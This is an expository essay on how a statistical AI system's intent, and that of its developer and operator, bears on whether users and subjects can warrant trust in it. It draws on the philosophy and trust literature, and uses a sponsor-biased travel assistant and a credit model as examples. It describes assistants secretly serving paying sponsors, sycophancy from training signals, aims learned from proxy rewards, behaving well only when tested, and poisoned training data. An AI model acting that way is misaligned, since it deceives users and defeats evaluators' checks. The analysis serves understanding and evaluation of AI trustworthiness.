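# Judging the intentions of statistical AI systems, and how intent bears on trust

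## Intent, trust and the parties involved

A statistical AI system's behaviour comes from parameters, which are numbers its makers fitted to data, rather than from rules they wrote. Examples include chatbots and travel assistants built on language models, and the models many banks use to score loan applications. People who depend on such a system usually want to know how well it works. They may also want to know whose goals it serves. Philosophers, management researchers, engineers who study automation and machine-learning researchers have all written about that question, but they often mean different things by "intent".

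The travel example comes from *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024). A traveller books holidays through an AI assistant and thinks of it as something like a friend who knows her tastes. However, the assistant is designed to favour flights and hotels from companies that have paid for access to her. It may still be competent. It may read her dates correctly, complete the booking without errors and even list a decent flight first, but she is mistaken about why that flight comes first.

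The other example is a credit model, which *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) uses to show that people on two sides of a decision face different risks. A loan officer enters an applicant's details and receives a score. If the score is wrong, the officer may approve someone who later defaults, or the applicant may be refused a loan he deserves or charged a higher interest rate on it. A model that scored every doubtful case as a bad risk would protect the officer rather well but do little to protect the applicant.

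### The parties

The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The operator builds a product on the model and gives the model its instructions within that product. Sometimes the developer is also the operator. The user gives the system tasks or acts on its output, and the subject is the person the output is about.

In the travel example, an AI company might train a general language model, and a travel firm might build the assistant on it and sell the preferential placement. The traveller is the user, and there is no separate subject unless she is booking for somebody else. In the credit example, the lender is the operator and may have trained the model or bought it from a vendor. The loan officer is the user. The applicant is the subject and probably never chose to have a model judge him.

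Real organisations are more complicated than this. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles around a machine-learning system. In its loan scenario, the employee who deals with the applicant may simply pass on a decision whose logic senior staff have already settled. (The paper calls this employee an "operator", which in the vocabulary used above is a user.) Earlier borrowers whose records were used to train the system are called "data-subjects", and they may not know that their records were used. The interests of these people conflict. An applicant would like to learn what would improve his score, while the lender may fear that applicants who understand the model too well will game it.

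The parties also differ in what they can find out. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that developers can revise an assistant's persona, memory and behaviour at any time. Users have no access to the training data or evaluation procedures, and cannot independently verify that the system operates in their interests. Lange also argues that developers owe users duties like those of a trustee. That moral claim is contested, but the difference in access exists whether or not one accepts it. A subject can usually find out even less than a user. The traveller can repeat her search with other dates, but the applicant sees only one decision.

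### How a statistical system is made

The parties' purposes affect the system at different stages. The developer chooses a training objective, which is a formula that scores the model's outputs, and gathers data to apply it to. For a credit model, the data are records of past applicants. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) notes that the correlations the model learns are grounded in those applicants' repayment behaviour. A common objective penalises each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If the model put the chance of default at 10% for someone who repaid, the penalty is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11; if it put the chance at 90%, the penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the average penalty. Language models are first trained in much the same way, to predict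 the next piece of a text, and developers usually train them further on scores for whole answers, often derived from people's ratings. Nobody writes down a rule for what makes a good borrower or a good holiday. After training, the operator decides how the model is used. The travel firm writes instructions in ordinary language, which the model receives before the traveller's request, and connects the model to a booking service; the lender decides which scores lead to a refusal. A preference for paying airlines could therefore come from one sentence in the operator's instructions, or from the data and scores used in training, in which case no line of code would record it.

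### Three bearers of intent

"The system's intent" can mean the developer's purpose in building the model, the operator's purpose in deploying it, or an aim of the model itself, meaning an outcome that its behaviour is organised to bring about, whether or not anyone wanted it. Each may suit both the user and the subject, only one of them, or neither.

A developer that trains its model to give useful answers because useful answers sell serves the traveller well out of self-interest. If it instead trains the model on how pleased customers say they are, the model may praise a poor itinerary. Lange cites research that traces sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell users what they would like to hear, to training signals that users cannot see. A vendor of credit models that wants to predict defaults accurately has a purpose that fits the loan officer's needs. Whether it also fits the applicant's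 needs depends on how accurate the model is for people like him. Jacovi and colleagues describe a credit model that is right more often about some groups than about others, a difference that a good average can hide.

In the travel example, the problem is the operator's purpose. The travel firm sells placement, and the company that trained the underlying model may know nothing about it. A lender's purpose is more mixed. It wants profit at a tolerable risk, which serves the applicant when it leads the lender to refuse a loan that would have ruined him, but not when he is a sound borrower who could be talked into an unnecessarily high rate. The officer's interest mostly follows the lender's, although an officer who earns commission on each approved loan has her own reasons to prefer generous scores.

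Now suppose that nobody sold any placement, and that the developer rewarded completed bookings during training as a convenient stand-in for satisfied travellers. Training might then produce a model whose behaviour is organised around completing bookings, and which hurries the traveller past a cheaper fare that needs a day's thought, although neither company asked for that. But unwanted behaviour is not always evidence of an aim. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant that gives persuasive but unsafe answers because it was trained on a web forum where non-experts swap advice. That fault is serious, but it can be explained without an aim. A credit model that returns one number per application may also have nothing worth calling an aim, and it takes some work to decide what would count as one in a learned model.

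The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A regulator or a competitor can put pressure on a travel firm that sells placement, but correcting an aim that arose in training means finding it and retraining the model. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists favouring the AI agent at the user's expense and favouring the developer at the user's expense as separate forms of misalignment. It also lists favouring a user at society's expense, so a system can be perfectly loyal to its user and still be misaligned, as when the model a loan officer would most want harms applicants.

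### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

To trust another party is to accept being vulnerable to it because one expects it to be able and willing to act as one needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* lists the same elements and adds a test that goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier. A trusted friend's failure may be a betrayal, whereas an alarm clock's failure only disappoints its owner. The owner merely relies on the clock, which means acting on the expectation that it will behave predictably, without any view of its motives.

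Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) show in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* that predictability is not enough for trust. Their example is a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Employees can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news to themselves. Similarly, a traveller who has worked out that the assistant always lists paying airlines first can rely on it without trusting its ranking, and do quite well by skipping to the fourth result.

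A system is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if trustworthiness causes it, and they propose a way to check: measure people's trust, change how trustworthy the system is, and measure again. If trust does not change, something else was producing it, such as an attractive interface. In the travel assistant's case, the firm could end the paid placement and see whether the traveller's trust in the ranking changes. If it does not, her trust was never warranted, and it remains unwarranted even though the firm is now honest and deserves it.

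Jacovi and colleagues also insist on specifying what a system is trusted to do. The traveller may have good reason to trust the assistant to quote real prices but no good reason to trust it to rank them impartially. The applicant does not fit the definition of trust well, because he is vulnerable to the credit model without having agreed to be. His own trust may be barely relevant, but it matters a great deal to him whether the lender and its model deserve trust.

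### Where intent sits in two models of trust

Much of the research on trust in AI borrows from Mayer and colleagues' model of trust between people in organisations. In that model, one party's trust in another depends on the truster's general readiness to trust and on three perceptions of the other party. Ability is skill in the relevant domain. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Benevolence is how much the trusted party wants to do good to the truster, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Their example is a would-be mentor who is brilliant and honest but has no attachment to a junior colleague. The junior might hesitate to confess a mistake, because the mentor could use the confession to help the company at the junior's expense. Mayer and colleagues also predict that integrity will matter most early on, and benevolence more as the two parties get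 to know each other.

Intent corresponds mainly to benevolence, but not exactly. Mayer and colleagues note that "intentions" and "motives" are wider terms, which can include a wish for profit. A travel firm that gives honest rankings only because honesty is profitable would score low on benevolence as they define it, although its purpose coincides with the traveller's interest. Part of intent also falls under integrity, which a person can rate differently from benevolence. In *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, Singh and Mayer imagine a mortgage model that favours married applicants. A married couple who disapprove of such discrimination could rate the model high on benevolence, because it treats them well, and low on integrity.

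Singh and Mayer have to adapt the original idea of benevolence to bank lending. An applicant has no personal bond with a lender, let alone with its software, so they define benevolence as care for the applicant "and others like" him, and attribute it to the technology together with the organisation that runs it. Their caution is understandable, because the 1995 definition of trust applies to a party that the truster sees as acting with volition, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust a machine at all.

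*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) bases its model on machines such as autopilots and industrial controllers. The model also has three parts: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers developed it). Lee and See match these to the three perceptions in the older model.

| Trust between people | Trust in automation | For the traveller | For the loan applicant |
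|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | The assistant finds real flights at the right price | The model predicts repayment well for people like him |
| Integrity | Process | It ranks flights by rules she would accept | It weighs information that he would accept as fair |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Its makers built it, and the travel firm runs it, for her good | Its makers and the lender gave his good some weight |

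The last row is a problem because Lee and See define purpose as the degree to which people are using the automation within "the realm of the designers' intent", which equals benevolence only if the designers meant well by the user. That assumption is reasonable for an autopilot, since the manufacturer and the pilot both want the aircraft to stay in the air. It fails for the travel assistant, because the travel firm designed it to steer customers towards the airlines that paid. On a literal reading of the definition, the assistant therefore rates well for purpose when it fails the customer.

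The model also allows for only one party with intentions. Lee and See write that automation has no intentions of its own but "embodies the intentionality of the designers". That suits a conventional tool, whose makers specified directly what it does. Manzini and colleagues observe that learned systems have more freedom of action than hammers, cars or older rule-based programs and can depart from what their developers intended. They therefore judge the assistant and the developer separately, each on competence and on alignment with the user's interests, which combines benevolence and integrity. They acknowledge that their term "developer" is a simplification, since it covers both the company that trains a model and the company that builds a product on it. In the travel example, only the company that built the product may be at fault.

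Survey research suggests that people separate skill from intent when asked. Choung, David and Ross (2022), in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, surveyed a representative US sample about smart technologies and found two dimensions of trust. One was trust in how the technology functions, and the other, which they call human-like trust, includes the values behind its design. Trust in function had the larger total effect on whether people intended to use the technology. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) studied an assistant built into an online platform and found that perceived intelligence was most strongly associated with trust in the assistant's ability (a coefficient of 0.651) and least with trust in its benevolence (0.364). Both results concern what people believe about a system, and sincere beliefs can be wrong.

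## Arguments about whether trust depends on intent

Surveys can show that people care about a system's motives, but not whether they have good reason to.

1. To trust a system is to let it affect one's interests without checking everything it does, and so to risk harm.
2. The abilities that let a system serve someone's interests also let it work against them.
3. Evidence of ability therefore does not settle whether the system will help or harm.
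4. So competence justifies trust only if the system, and whoever controls it, also pursues ends that fit the truster's own in the matter at hand.

How much intent matters to trust depends largely on how much the system decides for itself. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports an expert consensus that defines trust in a medical AI system as giving it discretionary power over a specific task. A pocket calculator has no discretion, because a sum has one right answer, so anyone who wants that answer can use the calculator without wondering about its maker's intentions. The travel assistant has a lot of discretion, because dozens of flights may satisfy the traveller's request and it decides which of them she sees first. Greater skill can make things worse for her, because an assistant that knows her tastes well can pick out the one sponsored flight she will accept without complaint.

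Accounts of trust differ on how closely the ends of the two parties must fit. *Artificial intelligence and the ongoing need for empathy, compassion and trust* sets a high standard for medicine, arguing that patients accept the uncertainty of treatment only because they believe in a clinician's goodwill as well as her skill. The philosopher Onora O'Neill sets a lower one, in an example that Nguyen recalls in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, where a patient trusts a doctor simply for her professionalism and expects no goodwill. The lower standard is enough for the argument above, because the patient needs a doctor who will not trade his health for something else more than he needs one who is fond of him.

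### The assistant and the company behind it

Manzini and colleagues argue that whether an AI assistant deserves trust depends on its developer. An assistant deserves a user's trust if it can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with her values and interests. To build such an assistant, a developer needs the competence to make it capable, and the competence, motives and commitments to align it. Good intentions are not enough for alignment, because a well-meaning company may not know how to align a model.

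Manzini and colleagues also separate two meanings of "justified". Trust may be justified because the trusted party is trustworthy, or because the user's evidence gives her good reason to think so. A traveller who has read only glowing reviews may have good reason to trust an assistant that works against her interests. Someone whom technology companies have treated badly may reasonably distrust an assistant that would have served him well. They count such mistaken distrust as a harm, because it may be concentrated in groups that earlier technologies disadvantaged and may disadvantage them further.

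The developer's motives belong among the requirements mainly because they are a sign of whether the assistant's present behaviour will last. If an assistant is capable and its rankings suit the traveller, it serves her well today whatever the company wants, but the company can change it tomorrow. A firm that ranks flights honestly because honesty brings in customers may stop when an airline offers enough money, and the traveller will probably not notice the change. Manzini and colleagues observe that companies have an incentive to satisfy users, who otherwise leave, but that this incentive competes with others such as profit.

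In *AI and Trust* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier is more pessimistic about how that competition ends. He calls today's internet services "double agents" because people use them as if they worked for the user, when they also secretly work for their corporate owners. He expects AI assistants to do the same.

Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on knowing what someone is like, from social trust, which lets people deal with strangers because laws and security technology make strangers predictable. A person who wants a package taken across town can ask a friend or pay the post office. Both will probably deliver it, the friend out of friendship and the post office as a service. Schneier argues that people confuse the two when they think of a company as a friend, and that conversational assistants encourage the confusion. An assistant uses ordinary language,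 has information about the user's moods and history, and may have no real competitor. When it recommends an airline, the user cannot tell from the conversation whether the fare is the best deal for her or the AI company took a kickback.

Schneier's own examples show that the purpose-match argument should allow for safeguards, since conflicting ends do less damage where something dependable stops the stronger party from acting on them. An Uber passenger does not need a driver who wishes her well, because constant surveillance and star ratings keep both of them honest. By the same reasoning, the traveller does not need a benevolent travel firm, only one that cannot profit by misleading her, which is why Schneier looks to legislation for a remedy. He also assumes, without offering data, that corporations are "precisely as immoral as they can get away with". That is probably too strong for firms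 whose customers can easily check their work and leave.

Schneier warns that a criminal group or a foreign government may also tamper with a model or its training data. The model's answers could then secretly serve that group or government, even if the developer and the operator both mean well.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think it is a category error to speak of trusting an AI system. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, lists five components of trust between people. The truster is confident that the other person will do something, believes them competent to do it, is vulnerable to their actions, could be betrayed by them, and thinks they will act from a suitable motive. Ryan grants that AI can meet the first three conditions, but denies that it can betray anyone or have a suitable motive.

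Ryan denies that AI systems can have the motive trust requires, on either of two theories of that motive. On the affective theory, a trusted party acts out of goodwill and is moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. A program feels nothing, so nothing matters to it. On the normative theory, a trusted party honours a commitment and can be blamed for breaking it. Ryan argues that the blame for an AI system's failures belongs to the people who built and used it. A third, "rational" theory requires only a prediction based on past behaviour, which Ryan regards as reliance rather than trust. He supports this distinction with a borrowed example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but if they know his reasons, he can only disappoint them, not betray them, because they never trusted him.

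Ryan also worries that calling a self-driving car trustworthy may make it easier for its manufacturer to avoid responsibility for a crash by blaming the car.

Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, reach the same verdict and go further, finding it absurd that a person could be vulnerable to a machine in the sense that trust requires. That sense must be narrow, because their own opening case is of a couple who sued Google after its maps led them into a dangerous neighbourhood, where attackers robbed and seriously injured them. The paper is more persuasive on why people talk of trust anyway. A voice assistant does so many things that its users struggle to say what they rely on it for, and it usually answers without any sign of doubt.

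This objection weakens the purpose-match argument less than it first appears to. Ryan leaves room for trust in the people and organisations behind a system, as when an eBay user relies on the site's algorithms and trusts the company. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* likewise treats "trusting AI" as a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it. A travel firm has motives and can betray its customers, so they can still ask whose ends its assistant serves.

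Ryan's objection rules out trust in the model itself because models lack feelings and responsibility, but having an aim requires neither. If training had organised a model around completing bookings, the traveller would still have paid too much, even though Ryan could correctly deny that the model had betrayed her. Manzini and colleagues concede that an AI system cannot truly betray anyone. The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "trust", though Ryan's concern about responsibility is a reason to use it carefully.

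### Replies that keep the word "trust"

One reply, from Manzini and colleagues, is that reliance also fits AI systems badly, because complex learned systems are often hard to predict, whereas trust always involves uncertainty. But uncertainty cannot be enough for trust. The weather is uncertain too, and Nguyen observes that a farmer feels disappointed rather than betrayed when the weather turns bad.

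A more promising argument connects the machine with its makers. In *Intentional machines*, Starke, van den Brule and colleagues (2021) defend trust in medical AI on the ground that such systems manifest "technically mediated intentions". For example, a developer who decides that a missed tumour is much worse than a false alarm builds that priority into how the system reads every scan, whether or not the system has a mind. In the weakest version of the view, a patient trusts the system because she trusts the people who develop and regulate it. *Intentional machines* accordingly divides trust into reliability, competence and intentions.

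Indirect trust of this kind is justified only to the extent that the makers control what they made. *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, an interview study about tools for diagnosing rare diseases, accepts the idea but reports interviewees' reminder that one must also trust the tools' performance. Even if a doctor is right that the developers had good intentions, training may not have carried those intentions into the model.

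The philosophers Simion and Kelp base trustworthiness on obligations instead. As *Beyond the algorithm* describes their account, a trustworthy system is strongly disposed to do what it ought to do, and its functions determine what that is. Some functions come from the designers' intentions, others from a history of successful performance. Goodwill can increase trustworthiness but is not necessary for it. The travel assistant is hard for this account to handle, as it was for Lee and See's definition of purpose, because one of its designed functions is to steer customers towards airlines that pay the firm. A defender could say that the relevant function is the one the firm advertises to travellers. That seems right, but then what the assistant ought to do for them depends on what the firm promised, whatever the designers privately intended.

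Nguyen's account of trust does not depend on makers or their motives. In his sense, to trust something is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. A climber who trusts her rope does not keep wondering whether it will hold. The rope becomes something like a part of her own body, which is why its failure feels like a betrayal, much as a failing memory does. Nguyen argues that this is not really trust in the rope's manufacturer, because whether to trust an old rope depends on how it has worn since it left the factory, not on the manufacturer's goodwill. He adds that the makers of many learned systems can no longer understand them. He does not mean to replace the older accounts, and thinks that people often hold both kinds of trust at once.

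Intent is not part of Nguyen's definition of trust, but it matters to whether it is wise to stop questioning something. A rope doesn't fray faster because someone would profit from a fall, but a travel assistant may rank flights differently in just those cases where an airline has paid, and its owner can change it overnight. Nguyen warns that people who build a technology into their thinking open themselves to "subterranean tinkering" with it.

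*Caveat Usor* proposes combining unquestioning trust with vigilance. Users should not constantly search for faults, which would amount to distrust, but should be ready to start questioning the system if it shows signs of malfunction or unreliability. This is sensible advice for visible faults, but paid ranking gives users few signs to notice, because the flight exists, the price is correct and the booking goes through.

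### Trust as a forecast of behaviour

A different opposition comes from machine learning, where researchers usually focus on what a system will do. Jacovi and colleagues tie trust to a contract, which may be explicit or implicit. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep to it, and a user who trusts the model believes it can. The contract might concern accuracy, privacy or equal treatment of different groups.

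Jacovi and colleagues speak of trust rather than reliance because users attribute intent to AI systems. But they hold that the systems have no intent, and that a developer's intent shows only in which contracts a model can keep. When a user trusts a model because she trusts the company, they call this "interpersonal trust by proxy" and leave it for future work.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further and treats a model as a mathematical function. Given the same input, including any random seed, it returns the same output every time. A function is no more a moral agent than a sword is, so Shen drops benevolence and integrity from the list of things that make for trust and keeps ability and predictability. A contract then consists of some tasks, a distribution of data and a success test *S*, which equals 1 if the model passes and 0 if it fails. The model's trustworthiness on that contract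 is a probability:

P(*S* = 1 | *B*)

Here *B* stands for all the available evidence about behaviour, from test results to mathematical proofs about the model's design. Shen concludes that anyone who can run a model at will can evaluate it this way, even if nobody can see inside it.

Testing a fixed model has an advantage over judging a person, because the tester can repeat the same temptation a thousand times without the model remembering earlier trials. The tester can include a sponsor's name in some of the requests and leave it out of the others.

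Shen grants that the parties' interests raise a separate problem of "human-AI-human trust". It arises when one person deals with a model that another person or a company has deployed, perhaps with conflicting incentives. For instance, two nations can each be confident that the other's nuclear weapons work as advertised and still distrust how the other will use them. Shen describes such problems as common and especially important, but analyses them only briefly.

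This leaves less disagreement than one might expect. "Rank flights by my price and my dates, whoever has paid you" is a requirement about behaviour, and we can tell that an assistant that favours sponsors violates it without considering motives. If the traveller could write down every such requirement and test each one thoroughly, she would not need the idea of intent. In practice she cannot, because she will not think to specify, for example, that a list of hotels near the conference should include those that refuse to pay commission.

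The traveller also lacks the access that Shen's conclusion requires. Shen ranks people by how much access they have to a model. Developers can typically run it at will, someone using a research model through a rate-limited web application can run it only a little, and people who do not know the model exists rank lowest. The traveller ranks far below developers because she can test her assistant only by asking it about trips, and it may change next week.

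So the traveller has to predict behaviour in cases she has not seen. According to Shen, one can estimate performance directly with plenty of examples of the kind the contract covers, but without them one must infer it from other evidence. Jacovi and colleagues similarly hold that a test supports trust only if its cases match those in which the user will later depend on the model. What the traveller knows about intent can help her infer performance, and a simple calculation shows how much.

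### When intent adds to a track record

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a traveller thinks there is a 20% chance that her assistant serves an airline that has paid for favourable treatment, and an 80% chance that it is loyal to her. On each of her first fifty trips, the flight that suits her best is also the airline's, so a loyal assistant and one serving the airline are equally likely to book it. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if the evidence is more likely under one than the other. The fifty bookings therefore leave the chance that the assistant serves the airline at 20%.

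She does have fifty good bookings, and someone who judged by those alone would be very optimistic. Laplace's rule, a traditional way to forecast from a count, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which puts the chance of a bad booking next time at 1 in 52, or about 2%.

Now the sponsor's interests conflict with hers, because the sponsor's flight costs more and offers her nothing extra. A loyal assistant mistakenly picks it 10% of the time, and a sponsor's assistant picks it 80% of the time. Her overall chance of getting the more expensive flight is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, roughly twelve times what she would expect from the record. If she gets it, the chance that the assistant serves a sponsor rises to 0.16 ÷ 0.24, or 67%.

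| What the traveller has seen | Chance that the assistant serves a sponsor | Chance that it picks the dearer sponsored flight in the next conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No bookings | 20% | 24% |
| Fifty bookings without a conflict | 20% | 24% |
| The same fifty, then a conflict in which it picks the sponsored flight | 67% | 57% |
| The same fifty, then a conflict in which it picks the cheaper flight | 5% | 14% |

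She learns more from this one booking than from the previous fifty, because the two explanations predict different things only when there is a conflict. There is still a one-in-three chance that the assistant is loyal and made a mistake, and the result depends on her initial estimate. If she had started at 5%, the same pick would have raised the chance that the assistant is disloyal to only 30%.

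Knowing an AI system's intent sometimes adds nothing to a forecast of what it will do. If only one airline flies a traveller's route, her booking assistant cannot favour anyone. She also doesn't need a theory of its loyalties once she has seen enough cases where her interests conflict with a sponsor's. If the assistant picked the more expensive flight in two of twenty such cases, she can forecast a 10% chance for the next one by counting. By then, the theory that it serves the sponsor is almost certainly false, and she would forecast the same 10% from the theory that it is loyal to her.

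Intent matters most when a user learns about it from something other than the assistant's record. Suppose a traveler who has made fifty bookings through an AI assistant reads that the travel firm sells placement, and she raises her estimate of the chance that the assistant serves a sponsor from 20% to 90%. Her past bookings are just as good as they were, but the estimated chance that the assistant will favor the sponsor the next time their interests conflict with hers rises from 24% to 73%.

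Even a record full of conflicts can mislead if someone behaves well only when observed. Ryan's sexist employer may have treated his female staff impeccably for years, but that record would be a poor guide to what he would do if the sanctions disappeared. Similarly, a travel firm might switch off paid placement for any account it recognises as a tester's. A sponsor's assistant would then pick the more expensive flight only 10% of the time in tests, the same rate as a loyal one, so the tests would not change the 20% estimate.

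The calculation also assumes that the traveller recognises a conflict when one occurs, but to do so she would have to know which other flights were on sale and which airlines had paid. Jacovi and colleagues point out that data from real use are realistic but nobody controls what they contain, whereas an evaluator who builds a test set can choose the cases. An evaluator can construct fifty conflicts in an afternoon, while the traveller may book flights for years without seeing one.

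### People who cannot opt out

The purpose-match argument starts with someone who chooses to accept a risk, but the loan applicant does not make that choice. Jacovi and colleagues apply their definition of trust to applicants only "if they have a choice" about the model. Ryan notes that people who never delegate a task to AI are still vulnerable to it. Schneier writes that we sometimes have "no choice but to entrust ourselves" to the powerful.

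People can depend on something without trusting it. Nguyen quotes a trail-running manual's advice not to trust the churned-up ground beside a stile, although there may be nowhere else to step. The runner can slow down and place her foot with care, but an applicant who suspects the credit model can adjust very little unless another lender uses a different model.

Advice about when to trust is therefore not much use to him, but a skilled system can still harm him as easily as help him. If a lender imposes that risk on people who did not agree to it, it seems fair to require the lender to show that its ends are acceptable. This is an additional moral premise, which the argument about users does not need. He cannot reasonably demand that the lender's ends match his own, since a lender may properly refuse a bad risk, but he can ask it to give his interests some weight and to follow rules about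 what it may hold against him. Manzini and colleagues report a philosophical view that suits his position: where people cannot form beliefs about another party's motives, and especially where interests may legitimately conflict, the relationship should rest on assurances and guarantees that reduce the need for trust.

A loan applicant loses the same loan whether a model underrates him by accident or the lender tuned it to exclude people like him. But the lender's intent affects whom he can blame, and whether the lender is likely to correct the fault once somebody points it out.

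He has little way of knowing which of these has happened, or whether anything has gone wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fair model refuses 30% of applicants like him and an unfair one refuses 40%. If he initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model was unfair, one refusal raises that only to 25%. Someone who could examine a thousand such decisions would expect about 300 refusals from the fair model and 400 from the unfair one, and could easily tell them apart. Normally, only the lender and a regulator with the power to request its files have access to that many records.

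## What an intention is in a learned model, and why it is harder to read than a tool's purpose

It is fairly clear what it means for a travel firm to intend to favour the airlines that pay it. Its managers discussed the plan, signed contracts with the airlines and told their engineers to carry it out. A language model doesn't hold meetings or sign contracts, so anyone looking for an aim in one first has to say what it would mean for a model to have an aim.

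### Predicting a system by its goals

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess-playing computer's next move. The physical stance means tracing the machine's electrical state through to its printed reply, which would work in principle but take an absurd amount of labour. The design stance means following the program's instructions and assuming that every part works as designed. The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. A human opponent's best hope was therefore the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer has certain information and goals, and working out its most rational move.

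A person playing against the computer does not have to decide whether it really has beliefs. Dennett remarks that one could call them "Intentional whatnots" and arrive at the same predictions. On this view, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain or predict it. The same person can treat the computer as a rational opponent during the game and as a faulty circuit when it breaks down. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper on agents built from language models, quotes Dennett's later, stronger claim that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

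The traveller can take the same approach to her assistant. She assumes that it has information about fares and her tastes and that its goal is to earn commission, then predicts that it will rank a sponsored flight first whenever she might accept it. If the goal of pleasing her predicts the rankings better, she should attribute that goal instead. Nobody gains much by treating a thermostat this way, because anyone who knows how it works can already predict when the heating will come on.

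Predictions of this kind fail if the predictor misjudges the system's information or goals, and language models make both easy to misjudge. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that what a model seems to believe changes readily with context, and that models tend to treat a described situation as an invitation to play a role. An assistant might treat a hotel as full because of an email the traveller pasted in, then treat it as available in her next conversation. If it appears to plot on an airline's behalf, it may be playing a role that something in its instructions suggested.

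In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. But in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein survey the main theories of what makes an internal state represent something, and argue that language models satisfy key conditions of each. The traveller does not need this dispute settled, because she wants to know whether the rankings are organised around commission, and they could be even if the assistant's sentences meant nothing.

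### Intention as a reason for choosing

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention precisely enough to calculate with. Informally, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to collect the money, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the money were coming anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

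Ward and colleagues make this exact with a structural causal influence model, a diagram whose variables are facts about the world, the agent's decision, and utility (the number the agent acts to maximise). An arrow between two variables means that the first affects the second or, if it leads to the decision, that the agent knows the first when it decides. Each fact and each utility has a function that gives its value, allowing for chance. A policy is a rule that selects a decision based on what the agent knows.

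In a model of the travel assistant, the decision is which flight to list first. This decision affects which flight the traveller books, and her booking affects both the price she pays and whether the firm earns commission. Suppose the assistant's utility is 1 if the firm earns commission and 0 otherwise.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram contains a path of arrows from the decision to the outcome and another from the outcome to the utility. The agent must be able to affect the outcome, and the outcome must matter to the agent's utility. The agent can't intend that the traveller's conference go ahead, because no ranking of flights can prevent a cancellation, even though one would cost the firm its commission. Nor can it intend the price she pays, because its utility depends only on commission. The commission and the booking that produces it meet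 both conditions, but that isn't enough to establish intent, which also depends on the numbers.

Suppose that, of a hundred travellers, ten would book the sponsored flight wherever it appeared, fifty would book it only if it came first, and forty would never book it (the figures are invented). Listing it first earns sixty commissions, and listing the cheaper flight first earns ten. If the fifty commissions that depend on the ranking were guaranteed whichever flight came first, listing the cheaper flight first would also earn sixty, and the assistant would have no reason left to prefer the sponsored one. By the definition, the assistant intended those fifty commissions but not the other ten, which would have come in anyway.

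In symbols, let π be the policy that the agent follows, π′ an alternative, *U* the utility and *Y* a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π′, with *Y* fixed at its values under π]

and if no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would satisfy the inequality. E stands for the expected value. In the example, the left side is 0.60 and the right side is 0.10 + 0.50. The condition about smaller sets keeps side effects out while allowing for mixed motives. Ward and colleagues imagine a donor who gives to charity in order to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and who would keep her money if she could get only one of these benefits. She intends all three, but not the newsletter that the charity sends her afterwards.

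By the same test, the assistant does not intend the traveller to overpay. Even if she were certain to pay the higher price, listing the sponsored flight first would still earn more commission. An assistant can therefore repeatedly cost her money without intending to harm her. She has as much reason to avoid it as she would if it meant to hurt her, because its utility gives no weight to what she pays.

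An agent's intentions also depend on its beliefs. In an old philosophical example that Ward and colleagues use, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend this death. Similarly, an assistant whose utility is the traveller's satisfaction may list a sponsored flight first because it wrongly believes that the cheaper fare excludes luggage. Guaranteeing the commission would not change its ranking, but guaranteeing that her suitcase could travel on the cheaper flight would move that flight to the top.

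### Testing for intention from outside

Nobody can look up a real model's utility, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition that uses only behaviour. An observer fixes an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that this version agrees with the original if the agent finds the best policy after every change in its circumstances and chooses its policy over an alternative only when that policy does strictly better. In the travel assistant's case, the firm could say in the instructions that the airline has already paid its commission for the month, whatever customers book. If the assistant then stopped ranking the sponsored flights first, that would be evidence that it had been ranking them for the commission.

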